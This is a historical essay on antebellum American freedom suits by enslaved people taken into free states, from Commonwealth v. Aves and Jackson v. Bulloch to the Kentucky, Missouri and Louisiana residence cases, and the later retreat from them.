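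Curtis replied that property follows its owner. A merchant who buys a gold watch in New Orleans still owns it when he takes it to Boston, although he acquired it under Louisiana law. Curtis reached the same result by treating slaves as persons. Under international law, the law of a person's domicile generally determined their legal capacity or incapacity, and Med was still domiciled in Louisiana.

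Shaw answered the property argument by saying that the rule applied only to things that all nations treat as property. If a local law could turn people into property for every purpose, no state could stop owners from bringing slavery in. Louisiana could apply its rules on the sale or seizure of goods to slaves, but doing so had no effect in Boston.

The argument about incapacity is harder to answer. Dissenting in the Connecticut case *Jackson v. Bulloch* (1837), Justice Bissell gave the example of a Frenchman who visits the state with his twenty-two-year-old son. French law kept the son under his father's control until twenty-five, while Connecticut law released him at twenty-one. Bissell thought a Connecticut court would plainly leave the son under his father's control during the visit, and that an enslaved servant's position was no different.

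Shaw had already drawn a distinction that answers this example. People everywhere recognise the relations of parent and child and of husband and wife, and local law only regulates them. A Connecticut judge who respected the French age limit would be adjusting a relation that Connecticut also had, whereas Massachusetts no longer had any relation of master and slave to adjust. The distinction is convincing if a court may treat slavery as different in kind from other legal relations because it is unjust. Bissell denied that courts may do this, because he believed judges should leave the morality of slavery to legislators.

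### Why Aves needed a law on his side

Massachusetts had abolished slavery, but Shaw could not say exactly how. He mentioned the influence of *Somerset*, the Declaration of Independence and the state constitution of 1780, but called the question one of curiosity because everyone agreed that the constitution's declaration of rights had ended slavery if nothing earlier had. He added the general rule that anyone, Black or white, who enters a state is subject to its laws and protected by them. Med therefore did not need a statute that freed visitors' slaves, because Aves could keep her only if a law allowed it, and Massachusetts had no such law.

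The Massachusetts declaration of rights lacked a qualification found in Connecticut's bill of rights, under which men were equal "when they form a social compact". In 1837 all five of Connecticut's judges read their state's bill as covering only the parties to it, and not enslaved people, but they accepted that the Massachusetts wording was broader. Their reading is therefore weak support for the objection that the people of Massachusetts had adopted the declaration for themselves, and that an enslaved child from Louisiana was no party to it.

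A more serious difficulty is that courts often enforce rights that arise under another state's law. A couple who married in Louisiana did not need a Massachusetts statute to remain married in Boston. No Massachusetts law authorized anyone to detain Med, but that would not have mattered if the court could apply Louisiana law through comity, so the case depended mainly on whether it could.

### The case against comity

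Shaw reasoned that if Massachusetts had to respect the Slaters' claim for one summer, it would have to respect the claim of every visiting slaveholder, however many slaves he brought, "for any length of time short of acquiring a domicil". Because domicile depends partly on intention, an owner could live in Boston for years with enslaved servants, as long as he sincerely meant to go home one day. Under such a rule, Simmons would have kept the servant he lost by overstaying in Philadelphia. Shaw found this result "wholly repugnant" to the state's laws, and so refused to apply comity at all.

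Curtis reasonably replied that recognising a visitor's limited right to take a servant home need not mean recognising slavery without limit. In the extracts that Gillman and colleagues print, he pointed out that New York, Rhode Island, Pennsylvania and New Jersey had all passed laws that let travelling slaveholders take their slaves home. Pennsylvania's six-month limit showed that a state could allow visits and still prevent settlement. Curtis also argued that Louisiana was not a foreign country, and that Massachusetts's own peace depended on keeping the Union together.

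But legislatures set those limits, and they can choose six months because it seems about right. A judge who picks a number has to explain why the law requires it. Bissell, who would have let the owner keep his slave in the Connecticut case, thought that nothing could depend on "mere length of stay" while the domicile was unchanged. If he was right, a court that applied comity would have no natural limit to set short of a change of domicile, which was Shaw's reason for refusing to apply it.

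The statutes Curtis cited as evidence of the goodwill that states in a union show one another also help the other side, because a state that had to pass a law to give visitors this privilege may not have owed it to them otherwise. Shaw held that the states were as independent of one another in their domestic law as foreign nations, except where the Constitution provided otherwise.

Loring argued that comity depended on an exchange of favours, and that Massachusetts got nothing in return because it had no slaves for whom it could ask the same treatment. Southern states presumed that Black people were slaves, so a free Black citizen of Massachusetts who travelled south might have to prove his freedom or be sold. Under a South Carolina law of 1823, officials jailed Black sailors from northern ships until the ships left port. A captain who did not pay the jail costs faced a fine of $1,000 and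 at least six months in prison. Shaw did not rely on any of this, and his objection to comity would have applied even if the southern states had treated Black visitors well.

### The limits of the fugitive clause

In Melton's account, Curtis also argued that the fugitive clause proved a slave did not become free merely by breathing the air of a free state. In his view, the framers had dealt with runaways because those cases needed the active help of the law, and they could safely leave travellers to the goodwill of the states. Without that goodwill, oddly, an owner could demand the return of a servant who fled to Boston, but not of the same servant if the owner had brought her there to visit relatives.

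Shaw followed Justice Washington's decisions in *Butler v. Hopper* and *Ex parte Simmons*, which limited the Fugitive Slave Clause to people who had escaped. Med had not escaped, so the clause did not apply to her. Shaw regarded the Constitution as partly a treaty between states that wanted to extend slaveholders' rights and states that wanted to restrict them. He reasoned that parties to such a bargain choose their words carefully, so courts should not add to them. He also thought owners needed little more protection because they could decide whether their slaves travelled.

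Shaw also cited a Pennsylvania case about a child born in that state to a woman who had escaped from slavery elsewhere. In every slave state, the child of an enslaved mother was a slave. The Pennsylvania court nevertheless held that the Fugitive Slave Clause did not apply to the child, because the child had not escaped.

Shaw also rejected the abolitionist claim that the clause was void because it violated natural right. He reasoned that independent nations could agree by treaty to return each other's fugitives, so the states could agree to do the same in a constitution. If an enslaved adult had run away from the Slaters and reached Boston, federal law would still have entitled the Slaters to take her back.

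The contrast between the two owners is still odd, but it does not show that Shaw misread the clause. Curtis himself said that the framers had left travellers to comity, which a state can refuse to extend. Once the argument from comity had failed, the Slaters could not rely on the clause instead.

### A status unchanged but unenforceable

Shaw was cautious about saying that Massachusetts had freed Med. He wrote that slaves who came into the state became free "not so much because any alteration is made in their status" as because no law there authorised anyone to detain or remove them by force, and some laws prohibited it.

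On Shaw's account, the owner's claim to Med still existed in Louisiana, but nobody could enforce it in Massachusetts. A gambling debt is roughly similar. Suppose a man owes a casino money in a state that enforces gambling debts, then moves to one that does not. The new state's courts will not enforce the debt, but they have not cancelled it, so the casino can sue him if he moves back.

This caution fit the rest of his argument. He had insisted that Massachusetts could not treat Louisiana's laws as void within Louisiana, and a Massachusetts judge who declared that Med was no longer a slave anywhere would have come close to doing that.

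The distinction could decide whether someone who went back was free or enslaved. Shaw said he was giving no opinion on whether a slave who willingly returned with the owner would be a slave again, but he in effect gave one when he wrote that it seemed "a necessary conclusion" that such a person's condition had not changed. He cited *The Slave, Grace*, in which the English judge Sir William Scott held that a woman who had lived in England and returned voluntarily to the West Indies was once more a slave there. Courts and lawyers argued for decades over this doctrine, known as reattachment.

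*Commonwealth v. Aves*, a leading antislavery decision, gave enslaved people less than some southern courts did on the question of whether freedom lasted after a return to a slave state. The legal blogger elektratig (2007), in a post titled *Commonwealth v. Aves*, notes that courts in several slave states treated living on free soil as a real change of status, so the person remained free after coming back. Those courts usually required residence, not just a journey. But a note printed after Shaw's opinion quotes a Louisiana decision, *Marie Louise v. Marot*, which held that taking a slave to a country such as France freed the person immediately and that the owner could never reverse this. If the Slaters had taken Med home before anyone sought the writ, Louisiana precedent might have helped her more than Shaw's reasoning.

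Shaw had expressly denied that touching the soil or breathing the air of a free state changed anyone's status, but newspapers on both sides missed the distinction. The *Vermont Telegraph*, an abolitionist paper, announced that any slave who came to a free state with the master's consent was free the moment his feet touched the soil (quoted in The Liberator Files). Georgia's *Augusta Sentinel* read the ruling the same way and angrily asked southerners whether they would remain in a union with states "into which you dare not travel with your property" (Wong 2009, *Neither Fugitive nor Free*).

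### The cases Shaw did not decide

Besides willing return, Shaw set aside several situations in which an owner might have a better claim than the Slaters had:

- an owner had recovered a fugitive under the federal act and was taking that person home through a free state;
- an owner was genuinely moving from one slave state to another and had to pass through a free state on the way;
- an accident or necessity forced an owner to land in a free state, and the owner stayed no longer than necessary.

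Shaw hinted that an owner could take a recovered fugitive through a free state, since a law that grants a right also grants the means of using it. He gave no opinion on owners who had to pass through a free state with their slaves or were forced to land in one, and remarked that Massachusetts was unlikely to face such cases because of its location. They were more likely in New York, where ships from Virginia connected with ships to the Gulf of Mexico.

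Shaw's court faced an unplanned landing in 1844. A slaveholder in New Orleans put a boy on the brig *Carib*, bound for Trinidad de Cuba, but the Cuban authorities would not let the captain land him. The captain had freight for Boston and sailed there with the boy. Shaw set the boy free, according to a newspaper report that The Liberator Files reproduces. Nobody in New Orleans had intended the boy to reach Massachusetts, but he was not a fugitive, because the owner's agent had brought him. The case for necessity was weaker than if a storm had driven the ship into harbour, because the captain had also come to Boston to deliver cargo.

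In another case, Henry Ludlam of Richmond, Virginia, hired Lucy Faggins from her owner for a year and took her to New Bedford. The Liberator Files' *Case of Lucy Faggins, declared free in Mass* reports that Justice Wilde, who had issued the writ for Med, pronounced her free. A similar hiring had counted against Sally Henry, but only because of the wording of Maryland's act. In Massachusetts, the main question was whether any law authorised the detention, and a hirer could hardly have a better right than the owner.

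### Med, Anson and Betty

Shaw's rule protected people from removal against their will, so applying it required finding out what they wanted. Med was too young to have a legal will. Her mother could not decide for her because, as a slave, she legally had "no will of her own". The child therefore passed into the custody of the law, and Shaw placed her in temporary care until a probate judge could appoint a guardian. Melton writes that Isaac Knapp, the publisher of *The Liberator*, later adopted her. Knapp also published the lawyers' arguments and the judgment as a forty-page pamphlet. A copy is in the *Stone Collection* at the Mississippi Department of Archives and History.

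Slaveholders soon found it safer to deny holding anyone as a slave. In 1838 Samuel Sawyer, a congressman from North Carolina, travelled north on his wedding journey with an enslaved servant, John S. Jacobs. As they crossed into Pennsylvania, Sawyer told Jacobs to say, if asked, that he was free and worked for hire. Wong reads this instruction as a sign that owners knew about the abolitionists' lawsuits. Jacobs later escaped from Sawyer's hotel in New York.

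In *Commonwealth v. Taylor* (1841), the owner's side tried something similar. Mary Taylor of Arkansas was staying in Athol, Massachusetts, with Anson, a boy of seven or eight who had grown up as a slave in her husband's household. She told the court that she did not regard him as a slave while he was in Massachusetts, and that she would take him back to Arkansas only if he agreed. She was confident that he would agree, although he would be a slave again once he returned.

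If the judges had accepted this, any owner could have avoided *Aves* by disclaiming ownership in Boston and relying on a child's affection. In *Commonwealth v. Taylor*, Shaw saw no real difference between the two cases. He held that a child of that age could not judge or choose, and naturally clung to the people he was used to. The court disregarded Anson's wishes and handed him to guardians whom the probate judge had already appointed.

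This seems harsh on a small boy who would have to live with strangers, but letting him agree to go back would have been worse. If Shaw was right that a slave who went back willingly gave up the protection of Massachusetts law, a seven-year-old could commit himself to slavery for life by saying yes. Pennsylvania's 1788 rules on consent to removal had guarded minors against a similar danger.

Shaw added that a "very different rule" applied to people with enough intelligence and capacity to judge their own interests. A court would question such a person out of the owner's hearing, then let that person choose between staying free in Massachusetts and returning to the slave state with the owner.

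In *Betty's Case* (1857), abolitionists in Lawrence brought the case of Betty, an adult from Nashville who had come to Massachusetts with Louis Sweet and his wife, before Shaw. He held that she was free to stay or to leave, and she chose to go back with the Sweets.

What happened to her afterwards is uncertain. The *Lawrence American*, an antislavery paper, reported that she soon left the Sweets in New York and escaped to Cincinnati, where her husband, a free man, joined her. Sweet denied this in a letter that the *New York Herald* printed in May 1858 under the heading *The Way a Southern Female Slave Treats the Abolitionists*. He claimed he had bought Betty a ticket to Nashville, given her money and sent her ahead of the family because he had promised she could be home for Christmas. By his account, she travelled alone through Philadelphia, where Pennsylvania law would by then have protected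 her, and was now happy in Tennessee.

Neither account is reliable, because the paper wanted Betty to have escaped and Sweet wanted to humiliate the abolitionists. The speech he supplied for her, in mock dialect, is weak evidence of what she thought.

Wong places Betty among a number of enslaved travellers, often women and children, who would not give up their families for freedom in the North. Abolitionists found such refusals baffling. John Jacobs, who did stay in the North, recalled that thinking of his sister and a friend still in slavery had seriously tested his resolve. An adult could choose freely in a judge's private room and still face two bad options, because a Massachusetts court had no power over relatives who remained in Tennessee. Shaw's rule ensured that nobody would force Betty onto a ship, but it could not let her keep both her freedom and her life in Nashville.

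### Two years in Connecticut: Jackson v. Bulloch

Connecticut's highest court considered a case about a longer visit the year after *Aves*. Nancy Jackson was born into slavery in Georgia in 1813. Her owner, James Bulloch, brought her to Hartford in 1835 and kept her there for almost two years while the younger members of his family went to school. He lived in Connecticut for about half of each year, according to *Jackson v. Bulloch and the End of Slavery in Connecticut*, on the website ConnecticutHistory. In 1837 Jackson sought a writ of habeas corpus through James Mars, who acted as her next friend, according to the legal database OpenJurist.

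Bulloch's lawyers gave up the two arguments that Curtis had fought hardest for, conceding that comity gave slaveholders no claim and that the fugitive clause did not apply. Unlike Massachusetts, Connecticut had chosen gradual abolition, so about twenty-five people were still legally enslaved there in 1837. The judges therefore could not say that no state law supported slaveholding, and had to decide whether Connecticut's statutes covered this slave.

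The most important statute, from 1774, prohibited anyone from bringing a slave into Connecticut "to be disposed of, left or sold". Bulloch had not sold Jackson, and he had lived in the same household with her throughout, so the question was whether he had "left" her there.

Chief Justice Williams held that Bulloch had left her in the state, because to leave a slave there meant to let her remain. He compared the statute to a law against leaving a person with smallpox in a town, which someone would break even if he stayed at the patient's bedside. Under Bulloch's reading, Williams reasoned, a local farmer could hire a hundred slaves from the South for a term of years and use the contract to prove that he did not intend to leave them in Connecticut permanently. Slaves might then cultivate the state's fields again, even though the statute was meant to prevent their number from growing.

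Williams did not think the act reached travellers who were only passing through. New York and Massachusetts both permitted slavery in 1774, and he reasoned that Connecticut's legislators would not have wanted to offend such powerful neighbours by stopping their citizens on the road. He set no fixed limit for longer stays, which would depend on the circumstances, but he considered two years too long except in a case of "imperious necessity". He noted that Pennsylvania had allowed visitors six months and Virginia a year, and that no state with a limit had allowed two years.

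Williams gave a second reason, based on a 1784 Connecticut law that freed the children of enslaved mothers at twenty-five, an age the legislature later lowered to twenty-one. No resident could have held a woman of Jackson's age who had been born in the state, and he saw no reason why a visitor should have greater rights than a resident. Taken on its own, this argument would free a traveller's adult servant as soon as she arrived, which is hard to reconcile with his allowance for people passing through.

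The court divided three to two. Bissell, joined by Justice Church, said that the ordinary meaning of "left" did not fit someone whom Bulloch had kept with his family and intended to take home. A 1750 law had used the same phrase about enslaved Native Americans brought into the colony, and had let importers avoid the penalty by giving security to take them out within a month. Bissell concluded that leaving someone in Connecticut meant not taking that person out. He also found it strange to free Jackson under a statute that fined importers $350 and did not mention emancipation.

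He then asked when Jackson had become free. The majority accepted that she was a slave when she arrived and would have remained one if Bulloch had merely travelled through, so she must have become free at some point during the two years. Bissell could not tell when, and the majority did not say. A servant in Philadelphia before 1847 could work out whether she was free by counting the months of her stay, and one in Boston could refuse to leave from her first day. A servant in Hartford whose owner had stayed for eight months would have had to sue to learn whether she was free.

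Bissell was probably right about the ordinary meaning of "left", but Williams was right that Bulloch's reading would have allowed slaveholders to fill the state with slaves held there temporarily. The statute did not address a slaveholder who stayed for two years but still planned to go home. Bissell ended his dissent by saying he was glad that, if he was wrong, his error would not deprive Jackson of her freedom.

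The same law would probably not have helped Med. If she had spent the summer in Hartford with a visiting family, she would hardly have been "left" there, and at six she was far too young for the rule on adults. Her case succeeded because Massachusetts had no remaining slave law for a visitor to rely on and Shaw refused to apply Louisiana's.

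## Living in a free state: the residence rule in slave-state courts

Nancy Jackson sued in Connecticut, while she was still on free soil. Many other people who had lived in the North as slaves went to court only after an owner had brought them back to a slave state. From 1820, courts in the slave states of Kentucky, Missouri and Louisiana ruled for a good number of them. The judges held that an owner who went to live on free soil with a slave permanently lost ownership of that slave. A short visit did not free the slave, so lawyers argued mainly about what counted as living there.

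### Lydia's seven years in Indiana

Lydia was born a slave in Kentucky in 1805. Two years later her owner, John Warrick, moved to the Indiana Territory with her and her mother, Flora. A territorial statute of 1807 let newcomers keep Black people as servants for long terms. Flora agreed before a clerk to serve for twenty years. Lydia was too young to make an agreement, so Warrick registered her, and under the statute she owed service until she was thirty-two. In December 1814 he sold her to another Indiana resident, who sold her to a Kentuckian. The Kentuckian took her back to Kentucky and sold her to John Rankin, who knew her history when he bought her.

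Lydia sued Rankin for assault and false imprisonment, and won. Kentucky's highest court upheld the judgment in *Rankin v. Lydia* (1820). Judge Mills, writing for the court, said the judges would apply the law as it was, not as it ought to be. He wrote that slavery in Kentucky rested on positive law, "without foundation in the law of nature." He reasoned that if judges had to enforce enactments that made people slaves, they had to give equal force to the Northwest Ordinance, which made people free.

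Mills then explained why Lydia was still free in Kentucky. He defined slavery as one person's right to another's labour, whether or not the owner used it. While Lydia lived in Indiana, nobody in Kentucky claimed that right, and Warrick could not have it because he had settled under an ordinance that prohibited slavery. His right had therefore ended, not merely been suspended. Mills did not accept that Kentucky's "noxious atmosphere" could make a free woman a slave. Only a law could create the right again, and Kentucky had no law that enslaved a free person for crossing the Ohio River.

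Rankin's side objected that nobody in Indiana had ever acknowledged Lydia's freedom. Mills replied that a right can exist even if the people who would lose by it deny it, just as an heir can recover land from an intruder who never admitted the heir's title. He also thought Warrick had acknowledged her freedom, because the Indiana legislature could not legalise slavery and an owner who registered a child under its act was therefore claiming a temporary servant. If that claim was valid, Lydia owed service until about 1837. Mills did not decide whether it was, because Rankin had claimed her for life.

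Rankin's lawyer argued that if the Ordinance freed Lydia, it also freed every servant who crossed the river on an errand, attended a traveller, or followed an officer in the recent war. This objection seems to have worried the court most. Mills answered by citing the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who had written that visitors keep their property under the law of their own country, while inhabitants are subject to all the laws of the place where they live. On this view, the Ordinance freed the slaves of settlers but not those of travellers and sojourners.

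The Ordinance does not distinguish between residents and visitors, sensible as that distinction is. Mills relied on its sweeping words to free Lydia, then read an exception for visitors into them. He also had a practical reason. If Kentucky ignored the freedom of Indiana's Black residents, Indiana might retaliate by detaining slaves whom Kentuckians brought across the river for a few days. The ruling that freed Lydia also reassured slaveholders who had business in Indiana.

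### Winny's claim in Missouri

Winny's owners took her from Carolina to Illinois in the late 1790s, lived there for three or four years, and then moved to Missouri. She had been a slave in Missouri for about twenty years when a St. Louis jury found that she was free. In *Winny v. Whitesides* (1824), Judge Tompkins upheld the verdict.

Mrs. Whitesides, who still held Winny, argued that her right to Winny had revived in Missouri because Winny had not gone to court while she was in Illinois. Her lawyers compared her to a man whose horse is taken from him abroad under a law contrary to his own country's. If he later finds the horse at home, they said, he may take it back. Tompkins doubted that rule and did not think it applied. He reasoned that the Northwest Territory had belonged to all the states in common and that Congress had made its law as their agent, so Missouri had a duty to respect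 that law. He also cited the Dutch jurist Ulrich Huber, who taught that a personal right or disability acquired under the law of one place follows the person everywhere. An Illinois judgment could only have proved that Winny was already free.

Winny's owner also wanted the damages limited to a token sum, like the one cent the parties had agreed on in Lydia's case. Tompkins held that Winny could recover the value of her labour, and that a jury could award more if her owners had treated her badly. An owner who ignored the residence rule might therefore lose the slave and also owe years of wages.

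### Owners who chose to go: the Louisiana cases

The plaintiff in *Lunsford v. Coquillon* (1824) had lived for several years in Ohio, where her owner had moved from Kentucky to settle. When she tried to claim her freedom, he took her back to Kentucky by force. She later returned to Ohio and then came to Louisiana, where the state's supreme court declared her free.

The judges found support in the federal Constitution's fugitive clause, which barred states from freeing runaways. They reasoned that the framers would not have needed this clause unless states could otherwise free enslaved people from elsewhere, including those whose owners brought them in voluntarily.

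The defence said that Ohio's constitution gave the woman only a right to ask an Ohio court for freedom. The judges replied with the example of a kind owner in a neighbouring state who lets a slave go to live freely in Ohio. If freedom required a judgment against the owner, the grateful man would have to sue his benefactor the first time the owner visited Cincinnati. If the owner never came, slavery would continue in Ohio despite its constitution. The judges concluded that a slave became free automatically when an owner brought the slave to Ohio and meant to live there.

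They added that this could injure nobody, because the principle "acts only on the willing." An owner who did not want to free his slaves could sell them before he moved or leave them behind. The argument answered the complaint that Ohio was confiscating property, and it also limited the rule to people whose owners had chosen to take or send them. Missouri's judges applied the same limit in *Milly v. Smith* (1828), holding that a woman's residence in Indiana and Illinois would not free her if Smith was her legal owner and had not connived at her removal from Kentucky.

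The residence rule could injure a later buyer who had never been to Ohio, and by the time of a lawsuit he was often the person who stood to lose. Rankin had known the facts, but another buyer might not. The usual answer is that a seller cannot pass on a right he no longer has, and the buyer's complaint is against the seller.

Louisiana's judges were also willing to presume an owner's consent. In *Frank v. Powell* (1838), a boy's owner had taken him to Cincinnati and hired him out to an innkeeper, with a promise of freedom once his wages reached $150. The boy ran away after a few weeks, and Powell later bought him in Kentucky. According to *Anderson v. Poindexter* (1856), an Ohio case summarising several Louisiana decisions, the court presumed that the owner who took him to Ohio had consented to every legal consequence of the move.

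French law went further than Ohio's. According to OpenJurist's *Volume 8 — Louisiana Reports*, Marie Louise first sued in New Orleans for her daughter Josephine's freedom because the Marot family was bound to free the girl at twenty. In 1835 the court sent the case back for a new trial, and Marie Louise added a claim that the owners had taken Josephine to France. Two witnesses testified that French law freed slaves immediately, and the jury believed them.

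In *Marie Louise v. Marot* (1836), Judge Mathews agreed in a few sentences that Josephine, "being free for one moment in France," could not become a slave again. He did not ask how long she had stayed or whether the family had settled there. As in *Lunsford*, the judges asked what the law of the other place did, which explains the apparent inconsistency between the cases. They read Ohio's constitution as freeing the slaves of settlers, and had evidence that France freed any slave who arrived.

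### Intention, time and work

Tompkins had described residence in *Winny* as a matter of intention. An owner became a resident by staying long enough to show that he meant to make Illinois a home for himself and the slave. A jury could infer that intention from his conduct, since few slaveholders would state it in front of witnesses.

This definition did not fit owners who stayed in Kentucky and sent people across the river to earn money. Judge Tompkins recounted in *Vincent v. Duncan* (1830) that Vincent had worked for hire at the salt works near Shawneetown, Illinois, from 1817 to 1825. He was then tied up and taken to Kentucky. *Before Dred Scott* (Twitty 2016) opens on the afternoon in November 1829 when Vincent sued James Duncan in St. Louis. The court held that an owner who sent a slave to work in Illinois made him free, even if the owner stayed in Kentucky.

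In *Ralph v. Duncan* (1833), Judge Tompkins extended this rule to a man whose owner had only occasionally hired him out at a salt works. An owner who let a slave go to Illinois and find work for himself broke the law as much as one who moved there with him. Tompkins, evidently concerned for Illinois rather than for Ralph, thought letting a slave go alone was morally worse, because a slave supervised by his owner was less likely to get into trouble.

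Presence in a free state was not enough by itself to free a slave. In another Missouri case, *LaGrange v. Menard*, the owner lived in Illinois but employed the man in Missouri, and the man visited his owner's house only from time to time. He remained a slave because Missouri's judges looked for slavery carried on in a free state, and occasional visits did not amount to that.

### Denied intentions and delayed journeys

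Lucinda Carrington, a widow, was about to leave Kentucky for Illinois in 1829 when a man offered to buy Julia, whom she held as a slave, and warned her that Julia would become free in Illinois. Mrs. Carrington refused to sell and said she would hire Julia out in Missouri instead. She reached Pike County, Illinois, in late October, bought land and settled. Julia stayed with her there for about a month and worked two days for someone else, and Mrs. Carrington took the pay. Mrs. Carrington then sent Julia thirty miles to Missouri to be hired out. When Julia fell ill, Mrs. Carrington brought her back to Illinois until she recovered, and afterwards sold her in St. Louis.

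In *Julia v. McKinney* (1833), the trial judge told the jury that Julia could not win if Mrs. Carrington had never meant to make Illinois Julia's residence. This was a fair reading of the words of *Winny*, where the jury had to find that the owners intended a home for the slave as well as for themselves. Chief Justice McGirk rejected the instruction. The Illinois constitution of 1818 prohibited the introduction of slavery, and Mrs. Carrington had introduced it by keeping Julia at work in her new home, whatever she said she had intended.

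McGirk allowed an exception for travellers. He believed that the federal Constitution gave every citizen a right to pass through Illinois with slaves, although its text includes no such right. A traveller could stop for flooded rivers, serious illness or a broken wagon, but not for mere convenience, and had to resume the journey as soon as possible. Mrs. Carrington's lawyers argued that a widow newly arrived in the country needed a month to adjust, but she had bought land and was not travelling.

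The two days' work was a separate ground for freedom. The Illinois constitution also prohibited hiring people held to labour in other states, except at the salt works, and anyone hired in violation of this rule became free. McGirk saw no difference between hiring someone for two days and for a hundred. The court sent the case back for a new trial and gave no opinion on whether nursing Julia in Illinois would have freed her.

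Judge Wash agreed that there should be a new trial, but thought the owner's intention had to matter. He imagined an emigrant who breaks his leg in Illinois and spends the winter there with his slaves, a case McGirk's exception for necessity already covered. Wash's other example, a traveller who lets his slave brush an innkeeper's boots for twelve and a half cents or half a pint of whiskey, is harder to answer. If any hiring at all frees a slave, this one goes free, and a court can avoid that result only by asking what the owner meant to do.

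Edmund Melvin tried to avoid looking as if he meant to settle his slaves in Illinois. In March 1834 he arrived from Tennessee at his son's house in St. Clair County, Illinois, with two slaves, one of whom was Daniel Wilson. Someone had told him that the slaves would become free if he unloaded his wagon and made a home for them, so he left it packed in the yard. He had apparently hoped to keep them in Illinois by rotation, moving them out once a year. He learned that this would not work, so after three or four weeks he took them to St. Louis and hired them out. Melvin then went back to Illinois and grew a crop of corn on rented land. In July, when cholera was spreading in St. Louis, the slaves returned to Illinois and worked in the harvest.

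In *Wilson v. Melvin* (1837), Judge Tompkins held that all four of the trial judge's instructions had misdirected the jury, which had found for Melvin. The jury only had to decide whether Melvin had delayed unnecessarily before taking the slaves to Missouri. It did not have to decide whether Melvin was domiciled in Illinois or whether Wilson had gone there willingly. Nor did it have to decide whether Wilson was a resident, since "To acquire a residence, one must have rights," and a slave had none.

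This test works well for a family delayed at a river crossing, but Melvin had come to Illinois to live. As Tompkins observed, Melvin's journey ended in St. Clair County, and he went on to St. Louis only when it suited him. Nearly any delay was unnecessary for an owner who had already reached his destination, so the packed wagon did not help him. In 1788, Pennsylvania's legislature had similarly denied people who intended to settle there the six months it gave to visitors.

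By 1837, Missouri's judges required much less than domicile. An enslaved person could become free if they had worked for pay in a free state, or if their owner had settled there or kept them there longer than the journey required.

### Rachel and the army officer

Lieutenant Stockton of the United States Army had lived at Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota, for about two years when he married and decided he wanted a slave. In the autumn of 1830 he had an acquaintance buy Rachel in St. Louis and bring her up the river. She worked as a servant in his household for a year. The army then moved him across the Mississippi to Prairie du Chien, where he kept her until the spring of 1834, when he took her to St. Louis and sold her.

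Rachel had given birth to a son, James Henry, at Prairie du Chien. By November both belonged to William Walker. A Black man named John swore that he believed Walker was a slave trader who was about to take Rachel and her son down the Mississippi for sale, according to the court file transcribed by Washington University in St. Louis. A judge allowed them to sue.

Rachel had lived on both sides of the Mississippi, so she needed two laws to support her claim to freedom. Spalding's *Brief of Appellant to Missouri Supreme Court* relied on the Northwest Ordinance for her time at Prairie du Chien. The Ordinance did not apply at Fort Snelling, which lay west of the river. For her year there, the brief cited the act of Congress of 6 March 1820, part of the Missouri Compromise, which prohibited slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the lands west of the Mississippi, except in Missouri.

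Walker won at trial. The judge told the jury that Rachel's residence did not free her if Stockton's superiors had stationed him at the two forts and he had used her only to attend to himself and his family.

On appeal, Walker's lawyer, Gamble, relied on *Julia*. Missouri's courts treated the loss of a slave as a forfeiture for breaking the law, and they excused owners who had acted from necessity. Gamble argued that if a flooded river excused a traveller, military orders should excuse a soldier. Stockton could not choose to leave Fort Snelling and, Gamble said, was entitled to have his servant with him. Spalding replied that the army had ordered Stockton to live there, but nobody had ordered him to bring a slave.

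In *Rachael v. Walker* (1836), Judge McGirk called this answer complete. On Gamble's theory, an officer who owned slaves in Virginia could take as many as he liked to any post in the free states, and his convenience would override those states' constitutions. The regulations allowed officers certain servants, but did not let them substitute slaves for them where slavery was illegal. Stockton's case was especially weak because he was already living on free soil when he sent to a slave state for Rachel. He had chosen to introduce slavery there, and anyone who bought from him had to accept the consequences.

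Stockton's position differed from that of a traveller held up by a flooded river, for the reason Spalding gave. A flood or a broken wagon stops both the traveller and the slave with him. Stockton had to stay, but he could have sent Rachel back to Missouri at any time. Kentucky's judges had treated the servants of officers who marched through Indiana as travellers, but Rachel spent about three and a half years in garrison towns.

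Stockton did not go to Fort Snelling to make it his permanent home, and he could not have known how long he would stay. *Rachael* therefore confirmed that residence without domicile could free a slave. The rule mattered to any enslaved person whose owner served at a northern post, including Dred Scott, whose owner was an army surgeon at the same fort.

In *Rachel v. Walker*, the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. The ruling left Walker with little to argue, since nobody disputed where Rachel had lived. Missouri Digital Heritage's *Rachel v. William Walker* incorrectly says that the court declared her free.

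### How many people sued in St. Louis

The circuit court in St. Louis, across the river from Illinois, heard more of these claims than the printed reports suggest. Brophy (2017), in *Slaves as Plaintiffs*, a review of Lea VanderVelde's *Redemption Songs* (2014), estimates about 300 suits in the forty years before the Civil War. The Daily Journal's *Redemption Songs* gives 239 litigants, fewer than the number of suits because some people filed more than once or against more than one holder. Missouri's archivists had found 283 suits by 2003 (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Kennington (2017), in *In the Shadow of Dred Scott*, draws on the files of more than 300 enslaved people.

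Success rates depend on which cases one counts. The University of Southern Indiana's catalogue entry for VanderVelde's book suggests that more than 100 of the 300 suits, or at least a third, ended in freedom. The St. Louis Beacon (2012) reported that Anthony Sestric found more than 400 suits in the state archives but verdicts in only 168, and that the courts freed 85 of those plaintiffs, or about half. His percentage is higher partly because it leaves out suits with no known verdict. Both figures include people who claimed freedom on other grounds, such as birth to a free mother, so neither measures how often the residence rule succeeded.

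Missouri Digital Heritage's *Ralph v. Coleman Duncan* calls the years from 1824 to 1844 a "golden age" for these suits and connects it with *Winny*. Historians sum up the doctrine as "once free, always free." Missouri's judges always protected an owner who was really travelling and did not linger, so the website *The Freedom Suits* overstates the doctrine when it says that it applied to a stay of any length.

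### Why the courts began to retreat

Louisiana's legislature acted first, providing in 1846 that a stay in a free state or country would no longer entitle a slave to freedom, even if the owner had consented to the journey. In *Conant v. Guesnard* (1850), Chief Justice Eustis recorded that a trial court had rejected the claim of a woman whose sick mistress took her to France as an attendant in 1847.

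The judges were also losing confidence in their own precedents. In *Josephine v. Poultney*, Chief Justice Eustis was bound by earlier decisions to accept that residence in Pennsylvania had freed the plaintiff, but he told readers to compare *The Slave, Grace*, the English decision on reattachment that Shaw had cited in *Aves*. In *Liza v. Puissant* (1852), a Louisiana judge rejected the idea that one moment in France was enough to free a slave.

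At the same time, slave states were making it harder for owners to free people at home, and a journey north could get around the restrictions. In *Mary v. Brown* (1850), Louisiana's judges ruled for the slaveholder and cited a Mississippi decision about a deed of emancipation that a man had signed in Ohio. The Mississippi court had held the deed void as a fraud on the state's law and a dangerous example. By 1852 Kentucky had also tightened its law, so that emancipation there took effect only once the freed person had left the state (Post, 1985, *Kentucky Law Concerning Emancipation or Freedom of Slaves*). If a court recognised freedom gained in Indiana, a free Black person could remain in Kentucky when the legislature would have sent them away.

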